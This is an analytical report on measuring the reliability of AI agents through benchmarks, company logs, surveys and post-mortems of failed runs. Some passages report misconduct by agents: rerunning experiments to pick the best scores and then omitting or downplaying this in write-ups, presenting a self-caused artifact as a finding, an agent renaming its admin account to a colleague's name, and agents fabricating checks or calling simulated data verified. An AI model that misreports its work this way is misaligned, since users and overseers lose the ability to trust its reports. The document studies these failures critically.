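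Progress elsewhere may not be as abrupt. For *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) had experienced workers evaluate AI output on more than 6,000 text tasks drawn from a US government list of occupations. Across over 60,000 evaluations, they found that AI mostly improves steadily on many tasks at once, with little sign of sudden jumps on narrow groups of tasks. Progress may be more abrupt on freelance projects involving 3D models and video, because an agent has to operate several programs before it can deliver anything acceptable. Brand and Burnham (2026) point out in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that even a perfect score on these projects wouldn't mean agents could do a freelancer's whole job, since the projects are well defined and largely self-contained.

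### Partial credit and finished work

Epoch AI tested six models as agents on 11 tasks from its own staff's work, ranging from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the best two, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements Epoch would set for an employee. Yet Epoch would have rejected the work on every task or sent it back for revision.

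Both results can be true because finished work has to meet all its requirements at once. If an agent had an independent 65% chance of meeting each of ten requirements, it would meet all ten only $0.65^{10}$, or 1.3%, of the time. Real requirements aren't independent, and some matter more than others. In one of Epoch's pilot experiments, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too little room to answer, so 22% of the runs returned nothing. It then presented these as a key finding about the models. An evaluator could give such a report credit for its code and layout, but its main conclusion would still be wrong.

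Epoch had removed one task, making a basic chart, because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable one on the first try and staff had begun to hand this work over. The remaining results therefore understate how well agents do across Epoch's work as a whole, since a test that drops each task once agents can do it is left with only the tasks they can't do. In a November follow-up, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) found that none of six models met the employee standard, including Fable 5.2, which had matched or beaten professionals on 41.3% of the freelance projects. Meeting an organisation's standard on its own tasks can evidently be much harder than doing well on a public benchmark, even one with human judges.

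### Agents' reports on their own work

Few users of a deployed tool have evaluators to check its work. They often read the tool's own summary of what it did, and Epoch AI found that such summaries can be badly misleading. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment in which GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 were asked to invent a better way to train a language model. Each had 3,000 GPU hours and no internet access. Epoch compared their results with a method that human researchers had published too recently for either model to have seen.

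GPT-5.6 Sol achieved at most 35% of the human method's gain. Its method also slowed training down, and the figure fell to 15% after Epoch adjusted for this and excluded gains it considered outside the task. Fable 5's method brought no improvement. Both write-ups overstated how well the methods worked. When the agents stopped making progress, they repeated almost identical training runs, whose scores vary by chance, and used the better ones. With ordinary random variation, the best of ten runs of a useless method will on average score about 1.5 standard deviations above the method's true level. Fable 5's working notes described the reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but its write-up mentioned them only briefly and only for some measurements. GPT-5.6 Sol's write-up omitted them.

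A presenter makes the same selection by filming several takes and showing the best, but here the user may not know that there were other takes. The write-ups also described the new methods at length without making clear that these methods did little or borrowed from earlier work. Owen and Bye note that most of this wasn't directly untrue, and they leave open whether the agents were cheating or confused. Either way, somebody has to check the result and not just read the report. The experiment covers a single, very hard research problem, where an agent has more reason to make a failure look good than it would on a routine job, although users most need an accurate report when an agent fails.

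### Members of the public as users

A tool can also give good answers in tests without helping the people who use it. In an Oxford-led trial of medical advice, language models did far better alone than members of the public did with the models' help. A written test case includes all the relevant facts, but someone with a real complaint has to decide which symptoms to mention and may leave out the one that matters. If the reply lists several possible causes, that person then has to choose between them without the medical knowledge to judge which is right. A test of the model alone does not measure how often users leave out important symptoms or choose the wrong cause.

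### Tests that reject good work

Automatic graders also make the opposite mistake and fail correct solutions. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* explains that the tests in many coding benchmarks come from real pull requests, where developers wrote them to confirm one particular change. Such a test may require an exact error message or function name that the task description never mentions. The descriptions have a similar weakness, because they were written for people who could ask each other questions, which an agent in a benchmark usually can't do.

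Faulty tasks can greatly lower a score. Agents scored higher on τ-bench's airline tasks once researchers removed the 24 faulty ones from the original 50. If all 24 had been impossible to pass, a perfect agent would have scored 52% on the full set, and GPT-4o's 35% in 2024 would have corresponded to 67% on the sound tasks. The true correction is probably smaller, since an agent can pass some faulty tasks, and a wrong answer key can reward a wrong action. Impossible tasks also distort reliability measures, because they limit the highest possible pass^k but raise outcome consistency, as the unreadable Excel files did on GAIA.

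The two kinds of error needn't cancel out. METR's maintainers also looked at 31 changes that had failed the tests on SWE-bench Verified, covering 27 problems, and found a wrongly rejected solution for only one of the problems. The sample is small, so the true share could be as high as about 16%. Even that would be well below the share of test-passing changes that the maintainers rejected, which was about 60% before adjusting for noise. However, people had already screened SWE-bench Verified for unfair tests, and many other benchmarks have had no such check. Mantell and Stewart report that when Epoch AI reviewed eight benchmarks in October 2026, it verified one, found three flawed and lacked the information to judge the other four.

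## Measurements of tools already in use

The logs of a deployed tool contain the tasks that people gave it, including vague requests, half-finished code and jobs that changed partway through, whereas even a benchmark with human judges contains only tasks that its makers chose. In 2026 OpenAI published two sets of figures from such logs, both about the coding agents that its researchers use every day.

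### OpenAI's coding agents

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) used an automated classifier, itself an agent, to judge which tasks had succeeded. OpenAI grouped the tasks by how long it estimated a person would take. It counted only tasks whose real outcome it could establish, and its graph left out any point with fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users. Success rates generally rose between January and July at several levels of difficulty. But a person had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks estimated at four to eight hours of human work.

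In November, OpenAI published a second report titled *Research acceleration* (2026), subtitled *The jagged frontier*. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the report's estimates of how often agents finished a task without human intervention.

| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

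OpenAI used an updated method for this comparison, so the new rates don't simply continue the September graph.

Success depended more on the kind of work than on the length of the task. Between August 1 and October 18, agents succeeded unaided 79% of the time at monitoring training runs (watching a model in training for signs of trouble), but only 25% of the time at writing code for inference and serving, the software that runs a finished model for its users. The 79% may overstate the agents' ability. If nine runs in ten are free of trouble, an agent that always reports no trouble will be right 90% of the time without catching a fault.

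Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, interpreted the 25% to mean that agents failed 75% of inference coding tasks. This overstates the failure rate, because the 25% counts only tasks that agents finished alone, and they finished some of the others with help. The difference could be large. If more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed an intervention in October too, an unaided success rate of 35% would imply a total success rate above 70%. This estimate is rough because OpenAI had changed its method by then.

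An intervention can mean supplying a missing file path or spending an hour debugging, and a researcher at a desk may not mind supplying a path. The share of tasks that agents finish without help matters more as people run more agents at once. By mid-August, OpenAI's research staff were using 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of their own. If a researcher starts four agents on tasks of two to four hours, and each has an independent 46% chance of finishing alone, the chance of not having to step in or discard anything is $0.46^4$, or about 4%.

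In September OpenAI also announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. A system can have this capability and still fail at most tasks of that length. In the October figures, agents working alone usually didn't finish even tasks of less than a day.

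OpenAI's researchers nevertheless rely on these agents heavily. The median researcher used $2,400 worth of agent time a day in October, at the prices OpenAI charges outside customers. In answer to a hypothetical survey question, the median researcher was willing to give up 30% of the team's computing power or 40% of its staff to keep the agents. The researchers are experts who can read the code and rerun a failed task, so their enthusiasm doesn't mean the agents would be dependable without them.

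### Errors in the success rate

A company that measures success from its logs must decide how to treat tasks with unclear outcomes. OpenAI's September graphs left them out, which is reasonable only if those tasks succeeded about as often as the others. Suppose 30% of tasks have an unclear outcome and agents succeed at 46% of the rest. The true success rate is then between 32%, if all the unclear tasks failed, and 62%, if they all succeeded. It could well be in the lower half of that range, because a researcher who gives up on an agent and does the job by hand may leave no sign of failure in the log.

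The classifier may also be too lenient, as the automated judge was on the Remote Labor Index. If OpenAI's classifier accepted one failed task in five and never rejected a good one, a measured rate of 46% would correspond to a true rate of about 33%. The classifier has some advantages over a benchmark's grader, since a log may show whether the researcher went on to use the code. OpenAI acknowledges that such success measures are complex to develop and validate.

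A rate of 46% based on only 50 sessions has a standard error of seven percentage points, and more if sessions by the same researcher tend to succeed or fail together. The estimated human times are also uncertain, and overestimates make an agent look better.

### METR's November 2026 results

Two days after OpenAI's second report, METR published new benchmark results that look far more impressive. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found that time horizons on mostly software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. The best public models reached a time horizon of 27 hours at 50% success. METR had added much longer tasks with checkable answers because the old tasks had become too easy for the models.

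Models did worse when METR had to judge the quality of their work. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, METR asked models to design AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Models also scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. But METR rated the evaluation designs of recent models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" for models from a year earlier.

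A likely reason for this difference is how developers train models. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success, which works best when a program can check each result immediately. A unit test gives an answer in seconds, while finding out whether a research direction was a good choice may take months. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found a clear speed-up in several measures of progress around the arrival of reasoning models in 2024, but warned that the speed-up may not extend to tasks whose results are harder to verify. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such tasks to remain difficult to establish.

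Even on checkable tasks, the growth rate is more certain than the length of the horizon. METR usually treats the average time of the people who completed a task as the task's exact length. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for errors in these times, such as those from timing only a few people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But if the human times were all wrong in the same direction, by as much as people typically differ from each other, the horizons would change by a factor of 2.3. Counting failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. The analysis couldn't test whether METR gave harder tasks to stronger people, which could bias the doubling time as well as the horizons.

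### Naam's comparison

The day after METR's update, the technology writer Ramez Naam compared 80% horizons predicted from benchmarks with 80% horizons from OpenAI's and Google's own records of AI at work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) used the companies' models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks, to predict their horizons on METR's tasks. The predicted horizons were 33 times as long as the internal one at OpenAI and 41 times as long at Google.

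Naam also estimated a horizon of 26.7 hours for the best model from any company on September 1, which was 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's. These ratios imply internal 80% horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) is consistent with these short horizons. It found no significant acceleration of AI research and development from end to end. AI was automating some components of the work, but humans remained involved.

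OpenAI's published rates give a rough check on the 12 minutes. METR's logistic curve needs only two points. The middles of OpenAI's two bands, on a logarithmic scale, are 2.8 and 5.7 hours, a factor of two apart, so the slope for October is

$$\beta = \log_2\frac{0.65/0.35}{0.54/0.46} \approx 0.66.$$

Doing the same for March gives the following horizons.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
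| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The October figure of 16 minutes for the 80% horizon is close to Naam's, but both success rates behind it are below 50%, so it depends heavily on the shape of the curve at shorter task lengths. A constant-hazard curve through the success rate for two-to-four-hour tasks would give 49 minutes instead. The gap between METR's and OpenAI's figures is smaller at the 50% horizon, which is much closer to the data. METR's 27 hours is about 12 times OpenAI's 2 hours 13 minutes, though the best public model on METR's tasks may not be one of OpenAI's.

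The curves can also be used to check Naam's claim that the gap is widening. A horizon that doubles every 3.6 months would grow 3.8-fold in the seven months from March to October. OpenAI's fitted 50% horizon grew somewhat more slowly, by 2.6-fold, while the 80% horizon grew by less than a third. Under Ord's constant-hazard model, both would have grown equally fast. The agents seem to have become much better at completing long tasks some of the time but only slightly more dependable on short ones, although a two-point fit can't firmly establish this.

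### Objections to the comparison

Naam lists three objections from critics: the index may not be the ideal measure, Anthropic may simply be far ahead of OpenAI and Google, and some tasks in real use may be impossible.

The objection to the index is fair, at least for the largest ratios. Naam's 26.7 hours looks too long for an 80% horizon, because METR measured about that length for the best public models at 50% success. The 80% horizon was a quarter of the 50% horizon for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and about a tenth for Claude Opus 4.6. If 27 hours is the 50% horizon, those ratios give an 80% horizon of roughly three to seven hours. That is still 13 to 34 times as long as OpenAI's 12 minutes, so a smaller gap remains without the index.

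A lead for Anthropic could explain why the ratios of 33 and 41 become about four times larger when Naam uses the best model from any company. It wouldn't explain the original ratios, because these compare each company's internal results with benchmark estimates for its own models. There is little public evidence on whether Anthropic's agents also do better in daily work. Naam complains that Anthropic has not published data as detailed as OpenAI's, and that it made METR redact the most compelling evidence from an assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research.

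Impossible tasks lower the horizon more at high success rates than at low ones. A researcher may ask an agent to fix a fault that isn't in the code, or to use data it has no permission to open. If a fifth of requests are like this, no agent can succeed more than 80% of the time, and an agent that also fails a few of the possible tasks at every length has an 80% horizon of zero. Leaving out that fifth and fitting the same curves to the rest raises OpenAI's 80% horizon from 16 to 44 minutes in October, but only from 13 to 19 minutes in March. A constant share of impossible tasks could therefore explain much of the apparent lack of progress at 80%, but only a small part of a 33-fold gap.

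Whether these tasks should count depends on what the figure is for. Someone measuring the model's capability should exclude them. But they matter for measuring reliability, because a dependable tool would report the obstacle early, and a researcher who instead gets back a plausible result for an impossible task loses an afternoon.

OpenAI's requirement that nobody intervene also makes the comparison harder. A benchmark task has to include everything an agent needs, but people often leave things out of a request and supply them when the agent goes wrong. In computer-use tests by Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues, clearer instructions alone made agents more dependable. Some of OpenAI's interventions probably made up for an incomplete request rather than a weakness of the agent. The two sets of human times may not be comparable either. If METR's testers had to learn code that a researcher at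 OpenAI already knows, the same job would count as longer on the benchmark.

These corrections overlap, so multiplying them together doesn't give the remaining gap. Naam's ratio of 33 is best treated as a loose estimate, but the direction is well supported. OpenAI reports that its models do worse on tasks from its employees than on the easier-to-check tasks in METR's original suite, and Newsroom America notes that people disagree about how to interpret the difference. A 27-hour horizon doesn't mean that a buyer can leave a model to do day-long jobs unattended.

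### What people choose to delegate

Success rates from usage data also depend on what people decide to give the tool. They mostly hand over work that they expect it to do well, which makes a tool look more dependable than it would on a random sample of their work. As it improves, they try harder tasks, and the rate can then fall even though the tool has got better. A made-up example shows how:

| | Success on easy tasks | Success on hard tasks | Share of hard tasks | Overall success |
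|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spring | 90% | 20% | 20% | 76% |
| Autumn | 95% | 40% | 60% | 62% |

The tool improved at both kinds of task, but its overall success rate dropped by 14 points.

Overall success can also rise without any improvement in the agents if they are given different work. Suppose that OpenAI's researchers had used agents only for inference and serving code in March, and that monitoring had made up 39% of the agents' work by October. If the success rates had stayed at 25% for inference and serving code and 79% for monitoring, overall success would have risen from 25% to 46%. That is almost the same increase as OpenAI measured for tasks of two to four hours. The real change was surely less extreme, but OpenAI's September report did find notable increases in monitoring and technical help between January and August. OpenAI cautioned in November that researchers may have changed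 what they assigned to agents, so its figures don't isolate changes in capability.

Sorting tasks by length, as OpenAI did, removes only part of this problem. Two four-hour tasks can differ greatly in how clear their goals are, and researchers may hand over vaguer tasks as their trust grows. They may also divide a day's work into eight short tasks because they don't trust an agent with the whole. The log then records eight short successes and no long task, although a person did the planning that connected them. OpenAI found that high-level planning made up a minimal share of what its agents produced.

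Success rates are also harder to interpret when people run several agents at once. Suppose a researcher gives the same task to four agents, each with a 46% chance of success, and keeps the best result. If the attempts are independent, the researcher gets a usable result $1-0.54^4$, or 91%, of the time. A log would show a 46% success rate if it counted each attempt and 91% if it counted each request. Neither figure would include the time spent choosing between the results.

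A company can remove the effect of a changing mix of tasks by holding the mix constant. In the made-up example, applying the autumn success rates to the spring mix gives $0.8 \times 95\% + 0.2 \times 40\%$, or 84%, so the tool improved by eight points on the work that people gave it in the spring. This corrects only for differences the company has recorded. A stronger method is to save a random sample of real requests, with the files as they were at the time, and test each new version of the agent on that sample. But the sample would still contain only tasks that someone chose to delegate. To learn about other tasks, the company would have to sample at random from everything its researchers do.

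## Surveys and interviews with teams that run agents

Unlike OpenAI, most companies don't publish success rates from their own logs, so most evidence about agents in ordinary businesses comes from asking the people who build, run or buy them. The most detailed study is *Measuring Agents in Production* by Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2026). Between April and November 2025, they interviewed 20 teams whose agents do work such as processing insurance claims, holding phone conversations and diagnosing software faults. Fourteen of these agents were in full production and six were in final pilots.

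They also received 306 valid survey responses from people who build agents. The main results cover only the 86 respondents who said their agent was in a pilot or in production. Because every question was optional, many results are based on far fewer answers. The counts in the table are calculated from the published percentages, and the last column shows what the 95% confidence interval would be if the respondents were a random sample.

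| Finding | Answers | Share | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent runs at most about ten steps before a person intervenes | 41 of 60 survey respondents | 68% | 56–79% |
| People check whether the output is correct | 23 of 31 survey respondents | 74% | 57–86% |
| The team has no benchmark set | 15 of 20 interviewed teams | 75% | 53–89% |
| "Core technical performance" is the top challenge | 11 of 29 survey respondents | 38% | 23–56% |

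Two of these results are weaker than the study's summary suggests. In the summary, Pan and colleagues write that 74% of the agents depend "primarily" on human evaluation, but respondents could choose several methods. About half also used a language model as a judge, and 42% used fixed rules. The 38% covers more than reliability, because "core technical performance" also includes speed, scalability and computing resources. That category was still a much more common first choice than compliance and user trust (five people) or transparency and governance (one person).

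The interviews give better evidence that reliability is a problem. Sixteen of the 20 teams had their agents follow a predefined workflow, partly to keep them dependable. The insurance agent, for example, looks up the patient's coverage, then reviews whether the treatment is necessary, then identifies risks. It has some freedom within each subtask but can't change the sequence.

### Why the teams find reliability hard

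Pan and colleagues found three recurring reliability problems in the interviews. The most common was a lack of adequate tests, which came up in at least seven of the case studies. These teams had experts review the agent's work while they built test sets from scratch. Building a test set could take months of collecting and labelling examples in regulated fields, where little public data exists. A company that sells voice agents couldn't reuse one test set across its clients, because each client had its own tools and local dialect.

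Feedback from real use can also be slow. The insurance team may not learn of a mistake until it causes a financial loss or delays a patient's approval.

In at least five case studies, agents made more mistakes as tasks became more complex, especially when they had to combine different kinds of data. In at least five, teams also had trouble connecting the agent to older software with its own security and compliance rules. This mostly limited what the agent could do or where the company could use it, so it may better explain why deployed agents are so narrow than why they give wrong answers. The human resources agent had all three problems.

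### When a better model breaks a working system

Some teams found that a newer model made their agent worse. Teams write their prompts, harness and tests around one model's behavior, so a replacement that behaves differently can break the workflow even if it scores higher on benchmarks. For this reason, one team whose agent assists with software development kept older models running alongside newer ones. Teams were also reluctant to train models further on their own data because they would have to repeat the work whenever the provider changed the model. Fourteen of the 20 teams used models without any such training.

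The study gives no figure for how often upgrades cause failures, but an upgrade could raise the average success rate and still do harm. Suppose the old model always handles 90 out of 100 kinds of request, and the new one handles eight of the other ten but fails on three that used to work. The success rate rises from 90% to 95%, but some users find that a task they had stopped checking now fails every time.

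A team can catch the new failures before release by running the old and new models on the same saved requests and comparing the results one by one. Three-quarters of the interviewed teams had no benchmark set for this. They relied on methods such as user feedback and A/B tests, in which some users get the old version and some the new. If a team compares only the average success rates in such a test, it will choose the new model and miss the three new failures.

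### Why the study has no failure rate

Pan and colleagues found their participants through professional networks, industry meetups and a Berkeley online course, and companies chose whether to take part. They also limited the main analysis to agents that had reached a pilot or production. A team that had abandoned its agent for making too many mistakes would therefore be missing from the results.

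This selection affects some results more than others. Among respondents who had compared their agent with other software or with people doing the work, 83% preferred the agent. That is weaker evidence for agents than it seems, because a team that preferred the alternative would probably have dropped its agent and so wouldn't be among the 86. The selection matters much less for questions such as how teams check an agent's work, since the study set out to describe agents in use.

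Only 111 respondents said what stage their agent had reached, so the 86 agents reported as deployed can't be divided by all 306 to give a deployment rate of 28%. About four in five of the 111 agents were in a pilot or production, but that share isn't a success rate either, because it depends on who attends meetups about deployed agents. A 2025 commentary, *Enterprise agents struggle to reach production or find adoption due to reliability concerns*, wrongly described the survey as covering over 300 teams with agents in production, more than three times the real number.

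Pan and colleagues present the results as qualitative evidence about the leading edge of practice, not as estimates for all agents. The exact figures are probably also out of date. Teams reported using models including Claude Opus 4.1 and OpenAI's o3. Later models can work through much longer tasks, so some teams may since have relaxed their step limits.

### The claim that 95% of AI pilots fail

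People often quote the claim that 95% of enterprise AI pilots fail. It comes from *The GenAI Divide*, a July report by Challapally, Pease and colleagues (2025) for NANDA, an MIT project on networks of agents. Between January and June 2025, they interviewed representatives of 52 organisations, surveyed 153 senior leaders at four industry conferences, and reviewed more than 300 publicly disclosed AI projects. In August, a Fortune (2025) article with the 95% failure figure in its headline gave the sample as 150 interviews and 350 surveyed employees, which doesn't match the report.

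Challapally and colleagues use the figure to make three different claims. They write that 95% of organisations are getting "zero return", that 5% of integrated pilots are extracting millions in value, and that 5% of custom tools reach production. The chart behind the figure shows how many organisations reached each stage.

| | Investigated | Piloted | Successfully implemented |
|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose language models | 80% | 50% | 40% |
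| Embedded or task-specific tools | 60% | 20% | 5% |

The 95% includes the 40% of organisations that never investigated a task-specific tool and another 40% that investigated one but didn't run a pilot. A quarter of the organisations that did run a pilot succeeded, so by the report's own numbers it isn't true that 95% of AI pilots fail. For general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT, Challapally and colleagues estimate that about 83% of pilots led to implementation.

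The numbers are also rough. Challapally and colleagues call them "directionally accurate" and say they come from individual interviews rather than official company reporting. If the numbers describe the 52 organisations interviewed, about ten piloted a task-specific tool and two or three succeeded. Three successes in ten would fit a true success rate between about 11% and 60%.

A task-specific tool counted as successfully implemented if users or executives had reported a "marked and sustained" effect on productivity or on profit and loss. This measures business value, which depends on more than a tool's reliability. A tool that needs constant checking could pass if it let the company cancel an expensive outsourcing contract, while low use among employees would make even a tool that answers every question correctly fail.

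Accounts differ on how long the tools had to show returns. Engineering Enablement's *The AI Divide* (2025) describes an observation window of about six months after the first pilots, while the consultancy Zirous writes that the researchers measured returns six months after deployment. Challapally and colleagues found that companies with more than $100 million in annual revenue took nine months or longer to get from a pilot to full implementation. If the window started with the pilot, it was too short for these companies, and some of their pilots may have counted as failures while still under way.

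Unreliable tools probably caused some of the failures. When Challapally and colleagues asked about barriers to expanding a pilot, concern about the quality of the model's output came second, after unwillingness to adopt new tools. Some users complained that tools broke on unusual cases. But the researchers didn't measure error rates, and they attribute the failures mainly to tools that can't learn from feedback or remember earlier work. They name NANDA's own framework among the technologies that will help, so the project stands to benefit from that diagnosis.

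Later surveys show how much the apparent success rate depends on the question. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (2026) reports a survey of 1,719 people in 97 countries, conducted in May and June. Eighty percent said that AI had improved their own productivity. Only 37% attributed any of their organisation's earnings before interest and taxes to AI, and about 6% attributed at least 5% of those earnings to it and called its effect significant. Deloitte asked about production instead, and Fortune (2026) reports that a quarter of organisations had moved at least 40% of their AI experiments into production. None of these figures measures how likely a tool is to do a task correctly.

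### Surveys of trust

In July 2025, Harvard Business Review Analytic Services surveyed 603 business and technology leaders for a study sponsored by Amazon Web Services and the automation company Workato. According to Fortune (2025), 6% fully trusted agents to run core business processes on their own, while 43% trusted them only with limited or routine work.

The technology news site VentureBeat surveys companies on whether they let agents change live systems with automated tests as the only check. In *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes*, Plumb (2026) reports that, among companies that deploy autonomous agents, the share allowing this or planning to within a year fell from 75% in July to 56% in August. About 118 of the 140 respondents in August worked at such companies. In that survey, 32% of these companies already allowed changes without human review,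 but only for certain low-risk agents or changes, and another 24% were working towards it. The share expecting to keep human approval rose from 20% in July to 42% in August.

The two samples are only partly comparable. VentureBeat recruited each one separately, from readers and panel members who chose to take part, so it wasn't following the same companies. People with the final say on buying AI made up 44% of respondents in July and 53% in August. Plumb points out that support for unreviewed changes also fell among these buyers, from 88% to 61%.

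The larger share of decision-makers should have raised the August figure. If decision-makers made up the same shares of respondents at companies that deploy agents as in the full sample, support for allowing unreviewed changes among the other respondents was about 65% in July and 50% in August. Decision-makers were more willing to allow them in both months, so with July's mix of respondents the August result would have been about 55% instead of 56%. A 19-point fall is also unlikely to be due to chance, provided the July sample was about as large as August's.

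The samples may have differed in other ways, though. The share of respondents using OpenAI's own evaluation tools rose from 31% to 59% in the same month. Companies rarely adopt testing software that quickly, so August's respondents may have come from companies that already used more of OpenAI's products. In VentureBeat's June survey, which Machine Learning Times republished, about two-thirds of companies allowed or planned unreviewed changes. If all three surveys calculated this share in the same way, it rose by about eight points and then fell by 19 within two months, even though much of it consists of plans for the coming year. Companies may have become more cautious, but VentureBeat would have to question the same companies again to measure by how much.

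### Reported failures

In the August survey, 61% of respondents whose companies test agents before release said that at least one agent or language model feature had passed the tests and then failed customers in the past year. Such failures are evidently common across companies, but the figure doesn't measure the share of releases that fail. A company would have a 60% chance of at least one such failure in a year if it made 18 releases with a 5% chance of failure each, or only two releases with a 37% chance each.

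The number of releases may also explain an odd result from July. According to a summary of VentureBeat's *Agentic reliability and evaluations*, companies whose tests had already let a failure through were the most likely to remove people from the process. They may have learned nothing from the failure, but a company that releases many agents also has more opportunities to fail and more reason to automate its reviews. Failures and automated reviews would then go together even if the failures didn't affect anyone's decisions.

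Between June and July, the share of companies that fully trusted automated tests nearly tripled from about one in twenty, while the share reporting a failure that reached customers stayed at just under half. The increase in trust came mainly from companies that reported no such failure. Some of them may have dependable agents, but others may have released very little or missed their failures.

Many companies can't tell how well their agents work. *AI agent observability is struggling to keep up with hallucinations* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that 62% of IT professionals use agents to diagnose outages and that 56% can't measure the quality of the agents' output. In Pan and colleagues' survey, only 39% of those who answered had compared their agent with other software or with people doing the same work. An engineer can accurately report that an agent stops for approval after five steps, but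 can only guess at its error rate if nobody has measured it.

The choice of respondents also affects the results. Deloitte surveyed 501 senior US leaders between April and June 2026, but only from organisations that were at least piloting agents, so it left out those that had tried agents and stopped. Some surveys come from companies with a commercial interest in the results. Cleanlab sells software for catching AI errors, and its *AI Agents in Production 2025* (2025) found that fewer than one in three teams were satisfied with their monitoring and evaluation tools.

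Some of the teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed collect the data needed to estimate an error rate. They have a language model rate its confidence in each of the agent's answers, and experts check the low-confidence answers and a random sample of the high-confidence ones. Without that sample, errors in the high-confidence answers would reach users unnoticed. If the experts find no errors in the sample, the team can use the rule of three to put an upper bound on the error rate for high-confidence answers.

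## Post-mortems of failed runs and failed deployments

To learn how a tool went wrong and whether anyone could have stopped it, someone has to read the record of a failed run from the beginning or investigate a failed deployment, because an error rate shows neither. Researchers have read more than a thousand failed agent runs this way. Companies, auditors and journalists have published accounts of far fewer failed deployments, mostly ones that had already caused embarrassment.

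### How failed runs begin

In one recorded run, an agent in a simulated software company had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner where to find some code, then copy the code and start a server. The agent was logged into the company chat as an administrator, and it renamed its own account "Alex Turner" instead of looking Turner up. It then sent the question to a different colleague and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) uses this run to show how a failure can grow out of several odd steps when the agent never checks any of them.

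Their main study, from November, covers 95 failed runs by six multi-agent systems. The runs come from two research collections and involve no real customers. Most are attempts to answer hard questions by searching the web. Claude, a language model, annotated each run, recording where the fault behind the failure entered, what evidence contradicted it, and whether any agent responded.

Wang and colleagues haven't yet had people check these records. As a partial test, they compared 88 of the runs with existing human labels of the decisive mistake. The step Claude marked as the start of the failure was within one step of the human label in 59% of these runs. It was earlier than the label in 37 runs and later in 11. Some disagreement is natural because people marked the step whose correction would have saved the run, while Claude's task was to find the first step that sent it off course.

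The median fault occurred 18% of the way through the run, and about two-thirds of the run typically passed before the failure became visible. In 42% of the runs, an agent made a bad decision despite having the information to make a good one. In another 26%, an agent made something up, such as a search result or a check it had never performed.

In *Failure as a Process*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in a larger study with much more human checking. They examined 1,794 runs by coding agents that work through a command line, of which 1,184 failed. Claude drafted notes on each failure, and two people then read the whole run and settled every label. The median failed run lasted 27 steps. By step 7, half of the failed runs had made the error that decided the outcome. By about step 12, half were past recovery, meaning only that the agent never recovered after that point.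 The first visible sign of trouble typically came at about step 16.

These medians overstate how long there was to intervene. Within a single run, the typical gap between the decisive error and the point of no return was one step, and 39% of the failures had no gap. But a fifth of the failed runs stayed recoverable for more than ten steps.

In one of the runs, an agent using GPT-5 had to build a website inside a code repository. Its command to enter the repository's folder failed without printing an error, so the agent assumed it had worked and created every page in the wrong folder. Nothing looked wrong until step 23, when the version-control program reported that there was no repository. A single command after step 2 would have shown the agent which folder it was in.

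Zhao and colleagues attribute 58% of the decisive errors to poor use of available information, 33% to missing knowledge or skill, and 9% to the environment. The largest single cause, at 31%, was acting on an unchecked assumption, as in the website example. Wang and colleagues sorted their failures differently but also found that agents misused information more often than they lacked it. The exact shares may not hold for current agents. Zhao and colleagues tested models including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, which newer models have since overtaken, and the share of failures due to poor use of information ranged from 44% to 80% across the 21 combinations of model and harness.

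### Evidence that agents ignored

In 68 of Wang and colleagues' 95 runs (72%), something in the record contradicted the error before the run failed. In 88% of those runs, nobody acted on the contradiction, and most often no agent mentioned it. In 19 runs, an agent acknowledged the problem but carried on. For example, one agent noted that some distances to gyms were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified.

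These figures make agents look more careless than they are, because the sample contains only failures. Suppose agents come across contrary evidence in 1,000 runs, act on it in 800 and ignore it in 200. If 5% of the runs in which they act on it fail, and all of the runs in which they ignore it fail, there will be 40 failures of the first kind and 200 of the second. The agents will have ignored the evidence in 83% of the failed runs but only 20% of all runs.

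Zhao and colleagues also studied successful runs. Agents received signs of an error about equally often in successful and failed runs (74% and 72%), but they responded to at least one sign while recovery was still possible in 92% of the successful runs and only 37% of the failed ones. If these percentages refer to the runs that contained such signs, agents responded in about 56% of those runs overall. In 71% of the successful runs, the agent recovered from at least one error.

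The selection also explains why Wang and colleagues found no complete repairs. Agents tried to respond to the fault in 34 of the 95 runs, but none fully removed it. The study counted only faults whose effects reached the final failure, which excluded any that an agent had fully repaired. Its findings on how repairs failed are more useful. Typically, the agent changed its next action but kept the mistaken belief that had caused the trouble, and the same loop returned in a different form.

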